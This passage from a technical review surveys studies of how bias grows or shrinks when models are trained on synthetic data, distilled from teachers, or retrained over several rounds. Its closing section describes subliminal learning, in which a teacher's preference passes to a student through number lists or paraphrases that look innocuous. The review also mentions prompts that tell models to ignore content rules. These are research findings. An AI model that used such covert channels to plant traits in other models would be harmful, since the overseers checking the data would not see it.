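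Which group gained depended partly on chance. The ColoredMNIST images gradually came to resemble an 8, which was in the favoured class, so that class became dominant while the two colours stayed fairly even. In CelebA, the remaining faces belonged to the majority group but fell into the unfavoured class. Temperature always favours the more likely option, but a collapsing image generator can converge on a shape for reasons unrelated to the original proportions.

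Developers could easily miss the damage. When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier against the previous one's labels, accuracy was close to 100% and unfairness was close to zero. The decline in accuracy and fairness showed up only in tests on the original data. Replacing half of the synthetic data with real data greatly slowed the decline, although the real data could become less representative as badly served people left.

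### Sampling for redress

Wyllie and colleagues then tried to use the feedback loop to help disadvantaged groups. They drew on algorithmic reparation, a proposal by the sociologist Jenny Davis and colleagues that AI systems should redress past discrimination instead of treating biased records as truth. Their method, called STAR, selects training examples with an equal quota for each combination of group and label.

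Suppose a training batch has 100 places and there are two groups and two labels, so each of the four combinations has a quota of 25. STAR collects 125 candidates, uses classifiers to guess their groups and labels, and fills as much of each quota as it can. If only ten candidates belong to the rarest combination, all ten get in, and STAR fills the other 15 places with randomly chosen leftover candidates. A larger pool could make the four combinations more equal, but it would require generating and labeling more examples.

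In the chains of classifiers, STAR made the results fairer on three of the four datasets. It did not help on FairFace, where the generator supplied too few usable images of most racial groups to choose from. In the chains that also retrained the generator, applying STAR to the generator's training data worked better than applying it to the classifier's. This preserved more of the minority groups and, on ColoredMNIST and CelebA, made the classifiers fairer but somewhat less accurate. On ColoredSVHN, the groups were more balanced but the classifiers were less fair.

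The method may reuse the few minority examples more often, which would expose more of the minority's data to the errors of repeated copying. Its success is also hard to judge. On ColoredMNIST, after about 15 rounds, the two groups received favourable labels at increasingly similar rates, but their error rates moved further apart. Those error rates were measured against the original labels, which were designed to favour one group, so any method that corrected the favouritism would look worse on that measure. Wyllie and colleagues do not claim that equal quotas amount to justice, and they point out that no target mixture is neutral.

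### Biographies of nurses and attorneys

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, claim that a language model's bias grows before its quality visibly falls. If so, a developer who monitors only quality would notice the problem too late.

They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on 27,752 human-written biographies divided equally among 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the process for five rounds. In the seeded runs, the model continued the first 30 tokens of each real biography, so it wrote only about half of the text. In the few-shot runs, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

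To test for bias, they asked the model to choose between a person's true profession and one fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. For each of the 28 professions, they calculated how much the model's accuracy differed between men and women. They combined these differences into one equal-opportunity gap by squaring them, averaging the squares, and taking the square root, which gives extra weight to large differences. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

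The most important comparison is with a control that kept training on the original human biographies, reported in the paper's appendix. The table compares the three runs at the same number of rounds after the first training on human text. In all three, each round continued training the previous round's model.

| Further rounds | Gap, seeded | Gap, few-shot | Gap, human text only | MMLU, seeded | MMLU, few-shot | MMLU, human text only |
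|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 42.14 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 12.57 | 41.97 | 40.55 | 40.31 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 11.31 | 39.54 | 38.80 | 38.19 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 12.44 | 35.54 | 29.23 | 36.29 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 12.57 | 33.82 | 26.85 | 34.57 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 13.45 | – | 32.08 | 24.63 | – |

The control is good evidence that the synthetic text widened the gap. The gap never rose above its starting value with human text, but was above it in every synthetic round. The MMLU score fell almost as far with human text, so the seeded text was not the main cause of that fall. The more likely cause is that any model that keeps training on short biographies forgets other things.

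The claim about timing is weaker. Proskurina and colleagues stress that perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 in the seeded run, but they measured it on each round's training text. The improvement shows only that the model could predict its latest training text more easily, which would also happen if the text became repetitive. Perplexity also improved in the human-only control, from 16.07 to 12.01. The *Nature* experiment measured perplexity on real articles, where it got worse.

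The MMLU scores give the claim some support in the first seeded round, when the gap rose by 2.66 points and MMLU barely changed. But the gap grew most in the fourth round, after MMLU had already fallen by more than six points. In the few-shot run, the gap peaked in the second round, then fell almost to its starting level as MMLU dropped to what guessing would score. The model also got worse at recognising professions, and a model that makes more of its mistakes at random may treat men and women more equally.

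Better support for the claim comes from a different set of runs, in which each round of training restarted from the same early model so that damage from continuous training could not build up. With few-shot text, the gap rose from 13.18 to 18.90, while MMLU fell only from 42.14 to 37.31. The model also became slightly better at recognising professions, so a developer who tested only that ability would have missed the wider gap.

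Much of the change came from two professions, attorneys and nurses. By the fifth seeded round, the model recognised male attorneys 49 percentage points more often than female ones, up from 21 points at the start. It recognised female nurses 43 points more often than male ones, up from 9. The test offered only one alternative for each profession, so the model was calling female attorneys paralegals much more often than male ones, and male nurses physicians much more often than female ones. Without these two professions, the overall gap would have risen from about 13.0 to 15.6, less than half of the reported increase. The gap shrank for interior designers and changed direction twice for models (the kind who pose for photographs).

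The other measures of bias gave conflicting results. SoFA, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the same stereotype about different groups, doubled from 0.509 to 1.020 in the seeded run. But the score on CrowS-Pairs, which counts how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more probable than a nearly identical one, rose from 57.8% to 61.3%, then fell and rose again before ending at 55.6%. The control has no results for either test, so some of the rise in SoFA may come from repeated training rather than from synthetic text.

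### GPT-2 moves to the right

Political bias can also grow when the original training data is balanced. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. As in the *Nature* experiment, they trained each later model on the previous model's continuations of blocks of text from the original articles. They used a separate classifier to label the political leaning of the generated text.

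GPT-2 leaned right before the experiment, with 46.8% of its continuations classified as right-leaning and 47.9% as centrist. Training on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%, and training on synthetic articles raised it further, to a peak of 67.6% in the sixth round. The centrist share stayed at roughly a third during the synthetic rounds, so it was mainly the left-leaning share that shrank. In one example, an article about Donald Trump's difficulties over immigration turned into praise of his character, and "undocumented immigrant" became "illegal immigrants" after the first round.

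Wang and colleagues always had the model pick the most likely next word so that others could replicate their results. This setting favours common patterns the most, and it could account for much of the rise. They did not run the chain with ordinary sampling, which would have shown how much of the rise came from this setting.

They instead attribute the rise to what they call bias projection, in which training strengthens the parts of a model that were already biased. To show that this can happen without sampling error, they simulated a chain of fitted curves with 100,000 draws per round, and the curves grew narrower around the biased starting point. However, in each round they weighted every draw by its probability under the previous model. Weighting a model's own output this way squares its probabilities, as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does. The simulation therefore shows what happens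 when a preference for likely outcomes is built in, but it can't show that ordinary training creates that preference.

They also tested whether bias and collapse involve different neurons. Across 66 versions of GPT-2, they checked whether changes in the weight of each of 9,216 neurons correlated with changes in political leaning or text quality. They linked 3,243 neurons to political leaning and 1,033 to quality, and 389 were in both sets. Two unrelated sets of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap is about what we would expect if the two problems were separate. But these are only correlations, and with a 5% threshold, each search would flag about 460 neurons even if none were related to leaning or quality. Altering the neurons and measuring the effect on the output would give stronger evidence.

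Keeping 10% of the real articles in each round prevented the decline in quality and held the right-leaning share to 41.9% by the tenth round. Adding all earlier data to each round gave a similar result, at 42.7%. Deliberate overfitting, the remedy that worked for Taori and Hashimoto, helped only in the early rounds and made the text worse.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 only on articles from centrist outlets. The centrist share of its output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, even with 10% real articles in each round. They count this as bias amplification that persists despite a remedy for model collapse. But the output was moving closer to its all-centrist source, so by the definition used here, the model was inheriting the pattern more completely, not amplifying it.

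### When a model's own leaning wins

A bias can also weaken or reverse if each new model starts with its own leaning and training only partly overrides it. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers would favour new housing before training, and that training moves this figure 80% of the way towards the share in its data. If 70% of the data favours new housing, 64% of the trained model's answers will too. Training a fresh copy of the original model on those answers lowers support to about 59%, and repeating the process brings it just below 50% by the fifth round. Over many rounds, support approaches 40%, whatever the share in the original data.

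Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) report results that fit this pattern in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*. They made five collections of US senators' tweets, ranging from entirely left-leaning to entirely right-leaning, and trained chains of small language models on each. Each round started with a fresh model and added its output and new human tweets to the existing data. A larger language model rated the political leaning of the output. Strong leanings in either direction weakened. A moderate left-wing leaning grew, but a moderate right-wing leaning became left-wing.

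As the average bias weakened, the tweets also became less varied. Very left-wing and very right-wing tweets became rarer and neutral ones more common, while the share of moderately partisan tweets hardly changed. Kovač and colleagues suggest that neutral tweets were gradually replacing the extreme ones. Judged only by its average, the model would seem to be getting fairer, even as it stopped expressing some of the views in the source data.

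Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, found a similar pull without any retraining. They gave Google's Gemma-2-2b-it model 50 instructions about occupations, had it write five new instructions from each, and fed the results back in for three rounds at a temperature of 0.7. Their main measure was the share of instructions whose meaning was much closer to typical "male" instructions than to typical "female" ones, or the reverse. Across three sets of instructions, this share rose from 8% to 10.9% in the set that started lowest and fell in the other two, from 18% to 13.4% and from 27.3% to 20.3%.

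Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model's natural level of bias is around 11% to 13%. The figures moved toward that range, but the highest was still far above it after three rounds, and the starting value of 8% represents just four instructions out of 50. On a second measure, which counted stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs, bias rose in two of the sets and barely changed in the third. At a low temperature, bias can therefore fall on one measure and rise on another, because the temperature formula applies to the model's own probabilities, which may differ from those in the data it receives.

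### Image classifiers with smaller gaps

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, trained new image generators and classifiers on a mixture of real and generated pictures in each of up to ten rounds. They kept all the real pictures and the generated ones from the last few rounds. They used CIFAR, a collection of small photographs of animals and objects, and Hard ImageNet, which contains objects that nearly always appear against the same kind of background.

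| Pictures and classifiers | What happened to bias | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Average gaps stayed level or shrank slightly; the worst-served groups gained with some classifiers and lost with others | Mostly rose |
| CIFAR, classifiers trained from scratch | Gaps in correct recognition shrank | Fell, by up to 20% for the smallest classifier |
| CIFAR, classifiers pretrained on other photographs | Gaps grew for more of the classifiers | Fell faster |
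| Hard ImageNet | Reliance on backgrounds fell | Fell overall, but some smaller classifiers improved |

Accuracy on CIFAR fell as the gaps between groups shrank, which makes the smaller gaps less encouraging. For example, if a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 65% for one group and from 70% to 60% for another, the gap shrinks from 20 points to five, but the results are worse for both groups. On Hard ImageNet, the generated pictures became much less realistic in the third round, which may have weakened the misleading link between object and background.

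Zhang and colleagues conjecture that each round of training multiplies a model's bias by a factor that depends on the dataset, the classifier, the quality of the generated pictures and how strongly the generator favours common cases. Bias grows if the factor is above one and shrinks if it is below one. They do not estimate the factor, so the conjecture describes their mixed results but can't yet predict new ones.

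A single generator can also have mixed effects on bias. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) took 2.8 million captioned pictures and replaced between 20% and 100% of them with pictures that Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, made from the same captions. They then trained models that match images to text. As the synthetic share grew, biases related to gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone rose on some tests and fell on others.

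Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why bias did not rise consistently. The original pictures may already have contained much the same biases as the generator. Stable Diffusion also often drew faces so badly that a model may have had trouble learning anything about the people in the pictures. If the second explanation is right, generators that draw clearer faces could make the bias worse.

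## Do language models inherit or exaggerate the opinions in their training data?

Language models usually exaggerate the more common opinion on questions that their training covered, and they lean towards it less strongly on new questions. This can happen in a single round of training. The size of the effect depends on the training method, and part of it comes from counting only each model's most probable answer.

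### An experiment with known mixtures

The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who controlled exactly how common each opinion was. They used OpinionQA, which contains survey questions that the Pew Research Center asked Americans between 2017 and 2021. They kept only the questions on which two groups' majority answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions comparing Democrats with Republicans, 156 comparing college graduates with people who had at most a high school education, and 104 comparing evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

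Liu and colleagues trained the models on half of the questions in each set. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, helped rewrite each of these questions in 25 ways, first by paraphrasing and then by swapping in synonyms. The answers still came from the survey. The training data came in eleven mixtures, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. In a 70/30 mixture on party, for example, 1,750 of the 2,500 rewritten questions favoured the Democrats' majority answer and 750 favoured the Republicans'. Liu and colleagues then tested the models on the original wording of the training questions and on the half they held back.

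They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, three base models that had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model produce several answers to a question, scores them, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

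Every training sequence began with SFT, because the untrained models chose the first option almost every time. Some stopped there, while others added DPO, GRPO or both. All stages before the last used a 50/50 mixture, so only the last stage had imbalanced data.

As before, a model's agreement score with group 1 (Agr) is its matches with that group's majority answers divided by its matches with either group's. The amplification score compares this with p, group 1's share of the training data:

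Amp = Agr − p when p is above 0.5, and p − Agr when p is below 0.5

For example, when Llama was trained with SFT and then DPO on data where 70% of the answers were graduates', its agreement score with graduates was 0.97 and its amplification was 0.27, out of a possible 0.30. When the last stage was GRPO on data where 70% of the answers were evangelicals', its agreement score with evangelicals was 0.73 and its amplification was only 0.03.

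The next table shows amplification in percentage points, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight unequal mixtures between 10% and 90%. The highest possible average is 25.

| Training sequence | Covered questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

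On covered questions, every sequence exaggerated the majority on average, as did 44 of the 45 combinations of model, sequence and pair of groups. In further tests on the party questions, the exaggeration persisted when Liu and colleagues changed the random seed, started from models that already followed instructions, or trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on. It also persisted when the training data contained five general-knowledge questions for every opinion question.

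### Where the exaggeration comes from

Each training method can exaggerate opinions in a different way. A model trained with SFT could copy a 70/30 mixture perfectly and still have an agreement score of 1, because Liu and colleagues recorded only its most probable answer to each question. The models were unsure of their answers after SFT on a 50/50 mixture and almost certain after SFT on one group's answers alone, which is consistent with this explanation.

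DPO can push the probabilities themselves past the mixture. If training continues until the DPO objective can't improve further, the odds between the two answers become

new odds = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The setting β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, and Liu and colleagues used 0.1. With that value, a model that starts at even odds would turn a 70/30 mixture into odds of about 4,800 to 1. This is the same as sampling from the mixture at a temperature of 0.1. Actual training stops well before this limit but moves the model toward it.

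GRPO also rewards exaggeration. Each time a question came up in training, Liu and colleagues drew one group's answer at random, in proportion to the mixture, and gave credit only for that answer. With a 70/30 mixture, a model that always gives the majority answer gets credit 70% of the time, while one that copies the mixture gets it only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

Yet the sequences that ended in GRPO exaggerated least. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a model's sampled answers all agree, their scores barely differ, so the model has little to learn from. DPO makes models confident, which would explain why GRPO had the least effect when it followed DPO. In one such run, the last stage contained no evangelical answers, but the model still had an agreement score of 0.15 with evangelicals. The low amplification therefore seems partly due to the model starting out balanced and learning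 slowly. A developer whose model already had a strong leaning could not count on the same result.

Liu and colleagues checked whether the exaggeration came from using only each model's most probable answer. They repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities and the full survey results, measuring which group each model was closer to. Amplification was smaller for every sequence, especially SFT, but it remained, so they concluded that using the most probable answer had not caused it.

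The new measure can also count a perfect copy as exaggeration, which weakens this check. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans say yes to a question, and a model trained on a 70/30 mixture says yes with a probability of exactly 70%. The model is 10 points from the Democrats and 30 from the Republicans, who are 20 points apart. Its agreement score is 1/2 + (30 − 10)/(2 × 20) = 1, which is the maximum amplification. For SFT, it is therefore unclear how much of the exaggeration comes from the model and how much from how the researchers read its answers.

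The distinction matters to anyone who uses such a model to generate more data. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would recover the minority opinion if the probabilities still match the mixture, but would almost never produce it if training has pushed them to 4,800 to 1.

### What majority answers hide

Using one answer to represent each group also removes the disagreement within that group before training begins. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Democrats and Republicans gave similar spreads of answers on many of the party questions, even though their majorities differed.

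Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support a policy. In a population that is 70% Democratic and 30% Republican, 52% of people would support it. A training file built from each party's majority answer would show 70% support, because it counts every Democrat as a supporter and every Republican as an opponent. If the model then gives the supporting answer every time, support rises 48 points, from 52% to 100%, and the file accounts for 18 of those points. The amplification score uses the file's 70% as its baseline, so it leaves out those 18 points.

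The file has no examples representing the 45% of Democrats who oppose the policy, so a model trained on it could learn opposition only as the Republican answer. A developer who asked a language model for each party's typical view would probably create the same kind of file, and would have no survey results to compare it with.

### New questions, reasoning and the order of options

On new questions, the models still moved towards the more common group, but less than the mixture did, so they weakened the imbalance. Most of the change occurred as the group's share rose from 30% to 70%, and the agreement score levelled off outside that range. Transfer was poorest for education, perhaps because graduates' views on one subject predict their views on another less well than a party's views do.

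Reasoning before answering greatly reduced the exaggeration on covered questions. GPT-5.4 wrote a short argument for each group's answer, and the models learned to write such an argument before choosing an option. Their agreement scores followed the mixture in the training data fairly closely, though they still learned the majority's preference.

Liu and colleagues do not explain why reasoning had this effect. After reasoning, the models were almost certain of their answers at every mixture. Small differences between questions may have led the models to one answer or the other, in roughly the proportions of the training data. Taori and Hashimoto's image classifiers behaved similarly on ambiguous pictures.

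The most serious doubt about these results is that they depend on the order of the options. When Liu and colleagues reversed the options, agreement usually moved in the opposite direction from the mixture. A model that had learned to answer "2" to a question apparently kept answering "2", although that number now stood for the other side's view. They conclude that the models had learned preferences tied to the option labels. The answers of models trained by others also changed most when the options were reversed, so this weakness is common. But part of what the experiment measures as opinion is still a habit of choosing certain numbers, which might not show up in a conversation.

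### Which later training can undo a preference

A developer who finds a political leaning in a model can try to remove it with further training. To test this, Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to give eleven copies of Llama different leanings, from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then continued training with each sequence and varied the mixture in the last stage.

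A second round of SFT on a mixture that was between 40% and 60% Democratic brought every copy of the model to equal agreement with both parties, whatever its starting point.

DPO kept more of the original leaning, as its formula predicts. With a 50/50 mixture, p/(1 − p) is 1, so the starting odds don't change and balanced data doesn't balance a model that already leans one way. The copy trained only on Republican answers still favoured Republicans after DPO on 60% Democratic answers, and became roughly neutral at 70%.

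GRPO failed completely on the same copy, which kept favouring Republicans even when the last stage rewarded only Democratic answers. GRPO can strengthen only answers that the model produces, and it sampled eight answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. If the Democratic answer has a probability of 1%, that temperature lowers it to about 0.14%, so only about one in ninety sets of eight would contain it. When all eight answers are the same, they earn the same score and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. A minority opinion can therefore become too rare for GRPO to recover, even though SFT could still restore it.

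Sequences that combined DPO and GRPO were the least reliable. With DPO before GRPO, no mixture in the last stage could restore equal agreement for four of the eleven Llama copies, five of the Qwen copies and eight of the OLMo copies. This sequence also exaggerated least when it started from balance, so developers can't assume that the method that exaggerates least is the easiest to correct.

A model may retain traces of its earlier opinions even after a successful correction. Liu and colleagues compared models that favoured Democrats after three stages of training. Some had done so from the first stage, while others had initially favoured Republicans. Training on just 40 examples of Republican answers to other questions reversed 28% of the Democratic answers in the first group and 83% in the second. After two stages, the difference was much smaller, at 26% and 37%. Two models with the same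 agreement score can therefore react quite differently to the next dataset.

### Teachers with opposed opinions

Synthetic training data often consists of one model's answers to ordinary tasks, with no survey questions. Liu and colleagues tested whether a teacher model's opinions still reach students trained on such data. For each pair of groups and each training sequence, they selected two Llama teachers with opposite leanings. In one pair, the teachers' agreement scores with Democrats were 0.72 and 0.26.

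Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three collections. WinoGrande tests the ability to work out which of two things a sentence refers to, MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues then trained three smaller models on the answers, with a separate student for each teacher and collection. They took the agreement score of the student whose teacher favoured group 1 and subtracted the score of the student whose teacher favoured group 2, so that any effect distillation had on both students equally would cancel out.

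| Model | Gap on covered questions | Gap on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama-3.1-8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The gaps are in percentage points. "Covered" refers to the teachers' training, since the students saw no opinion questions. The average gap was in the teachers' direction for every training sequence, collection, pair of groups and student. This consistency is the main reason to believe the result, because a gap of 1.5 points is only one or two answers in a set of 100 questions.

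The students inherited only about 2% to 9% of the difference between their teachers on covered questions, so a single round of this kind would barely change a model's politics. But the result shows that a developer can't make data neutral just by leaving out political questions. Other experiments have examined how models pass on traits through unrelated data.

The test is limited evidence about ordinary distillation because its teachers had trained only on opinions and did little better than guessing on WinoGrande. They answered 54% of its questions correctly, compared with 75% on MMLU. Two teachers that were good at WinoGrande would give the same correct answer to most questions, so their leanings could affect fewer of their answers.

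A habit of choosing certain option numbers may also have contributed to the effect. WinoGrande's options are numbered, like the survey's, and teachers answered "1" on anywhere from 13% to 95% of questions. The two teachers in one pair differed by 65 percentage points. This habit can't fully explain the effect, because it also appeared with MMLU's lettered options and GSM8K's written solutions. But Liu and colleagues don't report testing the students with the survey options reversed, which would help separate opinions from numbering habits.

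### Biographies, salaries and hiring

A political or social leaning on survey questions is different from a stereotype about people. When Liu and colleagues gave their models three standard tests of social bias, the results did not consistently follow the mixture of opinions. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* provides more direct evidence about stereotypes, from models trained on examples they had written themselves.

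The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write biographies of people in six professions and answer survey questions as people from four cultures. They mixed its output with real biographies and survey answers, so that synthetic examples made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of a fixed-size training set. They call this share the "bias ratio", although it doesn't measure how biased the data is.

They used six kinds of prompt to bring out different biases. Some described one person and others compared two, for instance by describing a man and a woman who worked at the same hospital and asking for a biography of the more outstanding one. Prompts of both types could state one characteristic, state several, or only hint at them through a name. For the biographies, they added a prompt that mentioned no gender. They then tested the trained models on ten tasks.

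| Task | Main change after adding synthetic examples |
|---|---|
| Naming a person's profession from a biography | More accurate for men, less accurate for women |
| Recommending a salary | Higher for both sexes, but more so for men |
| Choosing whom to hire from a list of names | Spanish names gained and Arabic names lost |
| Detecting bias and abuse (two tasks) | Worse, and worse still with more synthetic data |
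| Detecting hate speech, spam, and offensive or vulgar language (four tasks) | Usually better when 10–20% of the data was synthetic |
| Writing stories about named characters | More negative adjectives for Arabic culture at 20% and 50%, fewer for Spanish |

Some of the most harmful results came from comparisons that stated the characteristics openly and from single biographies that only hinted at them. The neutral prompt produced the largest disparities in hiring, so avoiding any mention of gender did not prevent them.

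A generator can replace opinions in the source data with its own. When Llama answered as someone from a particular culture, its answers differed from those of real respondents, more so for Arabic and Chinese culture than for Portuguese and Spanish. Real answers from those groups then made up a smaller share of the training set.

The reason accuracy fell for women's biographies is less clear. The researchers point to the dominance of men in Llama's original training data. But with the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for most professions, including professors and software engineers, and accuracy for women still fell. So the number of examples can't be the whole explanation. The synthetic biographies of women may have been less realistic. Because the training set had a fixed size, synthetic examples also replaced real ones, but that alone would not explain why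 accuracy rose for men.

The direction of the bias depended on the model. With GPT-4o-mini and a much larger dataset, women's recommended salaries and their share of hires rose while men's fell. The researchers suggest that earlier training for fairness had made this model favour women, and that training on its own examples strengthened the tendency. Four Qwen models behaved like Llama, and the larger ones were no less affected than the smaller ones. A distilled DeepSeek model behaved more like GPT-4o-mini.

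### Three attempts to block the bias

The researchers tried three remedies. The first was to warn the model, before each synthetic example, that the text might contain bias. This helped most when the model had to name professions, and less with hiring and cultural questions. With small amounts of openly comparative text, it could make the problem worse, perhaps by drawing attention to the comparison.

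The second remedy replaced names and cultural labels with blanks, and "he" and "she" with "they". It worked best when only 5% of the data was synthetic and the bias was explicit. It could not remove stereotypes from the rest of the text, such as a tendency to describe men's achievements but women's kindness.

The third remedy changed the training itself. It added a penalty for any difference between the model's average internal representation of the real examples and its average for the synthetic ones:

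penalty = (average for real examples − average for synthetic examples)²

This penalty was the most effective of the three remedies for salaries and hiring, especially with smaller amounts of synthetic data. But two datasets can have the same average and still differ in their rare cases, so the penalty does little to protect a small group. None of the remedies worked well for every task, and none helped much with cultural answers written from the viewpoint of a single stated culture. All three try to limit the harm from existing text, but developers can also choose in advance which values to put into the text.

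### Stereotypes after distillation from a reasoning model

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary chat models with models trained to reason step by step. Four of the reasoning models had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model. In one test, the researchers asked each model whether it agreed with stereotyped statements, such as a claim that rich people smell. Another language model judged the replies.

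With ordinary prompts, the students gave stereotyped replies 10.50% of the time on average, compared with 4.91% for the chat models. Kini and colleagues take this as a sign that distillation can pass on or amplify a teacher's biases. The individual students' results make the average less impressive. The last two columns below show results from prompts that told the models to ignore content rules but didn't name a group to attack.

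| Size of model | Chat model, ordinary prompts | Student, ordinary prompts | Chat model, rules removed | Student, rules removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16% | 39% | 6% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 2% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 14 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Nearly all of the increase with ordinary prompts came from the smallest student. With the rules removed, all four students did worse than the chat models, though three of them by only one to four points. When the prompts told the models to hate a particular group, the two largest students gave fewer stereotyped replies than the chat models did.

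Someone who replaced the smallest chat model with the smallest student would get many more stereotyped replies. The comparison can't show that the stereotypes came from DeepSeek-R1, because Kini and colleagues did not test the teacher. DeepSeek also trained the students from base models, two of them specialised in mathematics, that had not had the chat models' training in how to answer people. The students may have lacked good habits that the chat models had, rather than picked up bad ones from their teacher.

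The other reasoning models in the study can't settle the question either. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, gave stereotyped replies 43% of the time with ordinary prompts. But it is derived from the smallest DeepSeek student, so this result doesn't show that stereotyping rises without a teacher. To isolate the teacher's influence, researchers would need two teachers that stereotype at different rates and students that start from the same model, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

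## Can a trait pass through data that never mentions it?

A preference can pass from one language model (the teacher) to another (the student) through data that has no apparent connection to it, such as lists of numbers. Researchers call this subliminal learning. It is strongest when the teacher and the student start as copies of the same model, and it varies greatly with the trait, the model and the training settings. Liu and colleagues found a small effect of a similar kind when their student models picked up political leanings from school mathematics, and other experiments have found much larger effects.

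### Numbers from a teacher told to love an animal

Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated that team's main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and think about it all the time, then had it extend lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a correctly formatted list and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model that wasn't given the instruction, on those lists. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher that hadn't been given the animal instruction, and asked both students to name their favourite animal.

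The effect was largest in Qwen2.5-7B and smaller in Gemma 3 4B. Ministral-8B showed almost no effect with any trait. The researchers don't know why the effect varied, though they suspect differences in the models' earlier training.

Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals. In the most extreme case, the Qwen student whose teacher favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. Preferences also passed when the teachers wrote chess moves instead of numbers, though generally more weakly.

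A person reading the numbers would be unlikely to notice anything. For pandas, van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two teachers' lists apart, and its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. For every animal except pandas, the effect grew stronger as they shortened the numbers from three digits to one, although they had expected shorter numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal.

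The training changed more than the students' preferences. Qwen's share of valid answers to the animal questions fell from about 99% to about 50%, and it refused questions about politicians less often.

### Paraphrases with the same meaning

Few developers train models on random numbers, so Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested ordinary sentences. The teacher models were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, each told to love an animal and then asked to paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. The researchers kept only the paraphrases that another model scored as most faithful, and removed any that contained words associated with the animal. The student models then trained on 10,000 paraphrases.

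In a second test, the teachers paraphrased sentences that insulted their favourite animal, such as ones calling dolphins bullies. The table shows how much more often each student named that animal than a student of a neutral teacher did, in percentage points.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (may be chance) | not tested |
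| Elephant | 2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | not tested |

Only two of the five preferences transferred strongly. Cloud and colleagues, using number sequences, had found a 48-point rise in the preference for owls.

The insults did not block the effect, but they were a weak test because they did not make dolphins less popular on their own. A student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults named dolphins 34.4% of the time, slightly more than the untrained model's 31.8%. Gisler and colleagues suggest that text that does shift a student's opinion the other way might still block the transfer.

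Small differences in meaning may also have survived the filters. A second model rejected about 2% of the accepted paraphrases, and people checked only the ones it flagged.

### The argument over LoRA

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is a fragile by-product of one training method. LoRA leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small add-on. For a matrix of weights W₀, the trained model uses

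W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the change. The number r is the rank, which limits how many independent directions the change can have. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million weights, but a LoRA of rank 8 would train only 64,000 numbers for it.

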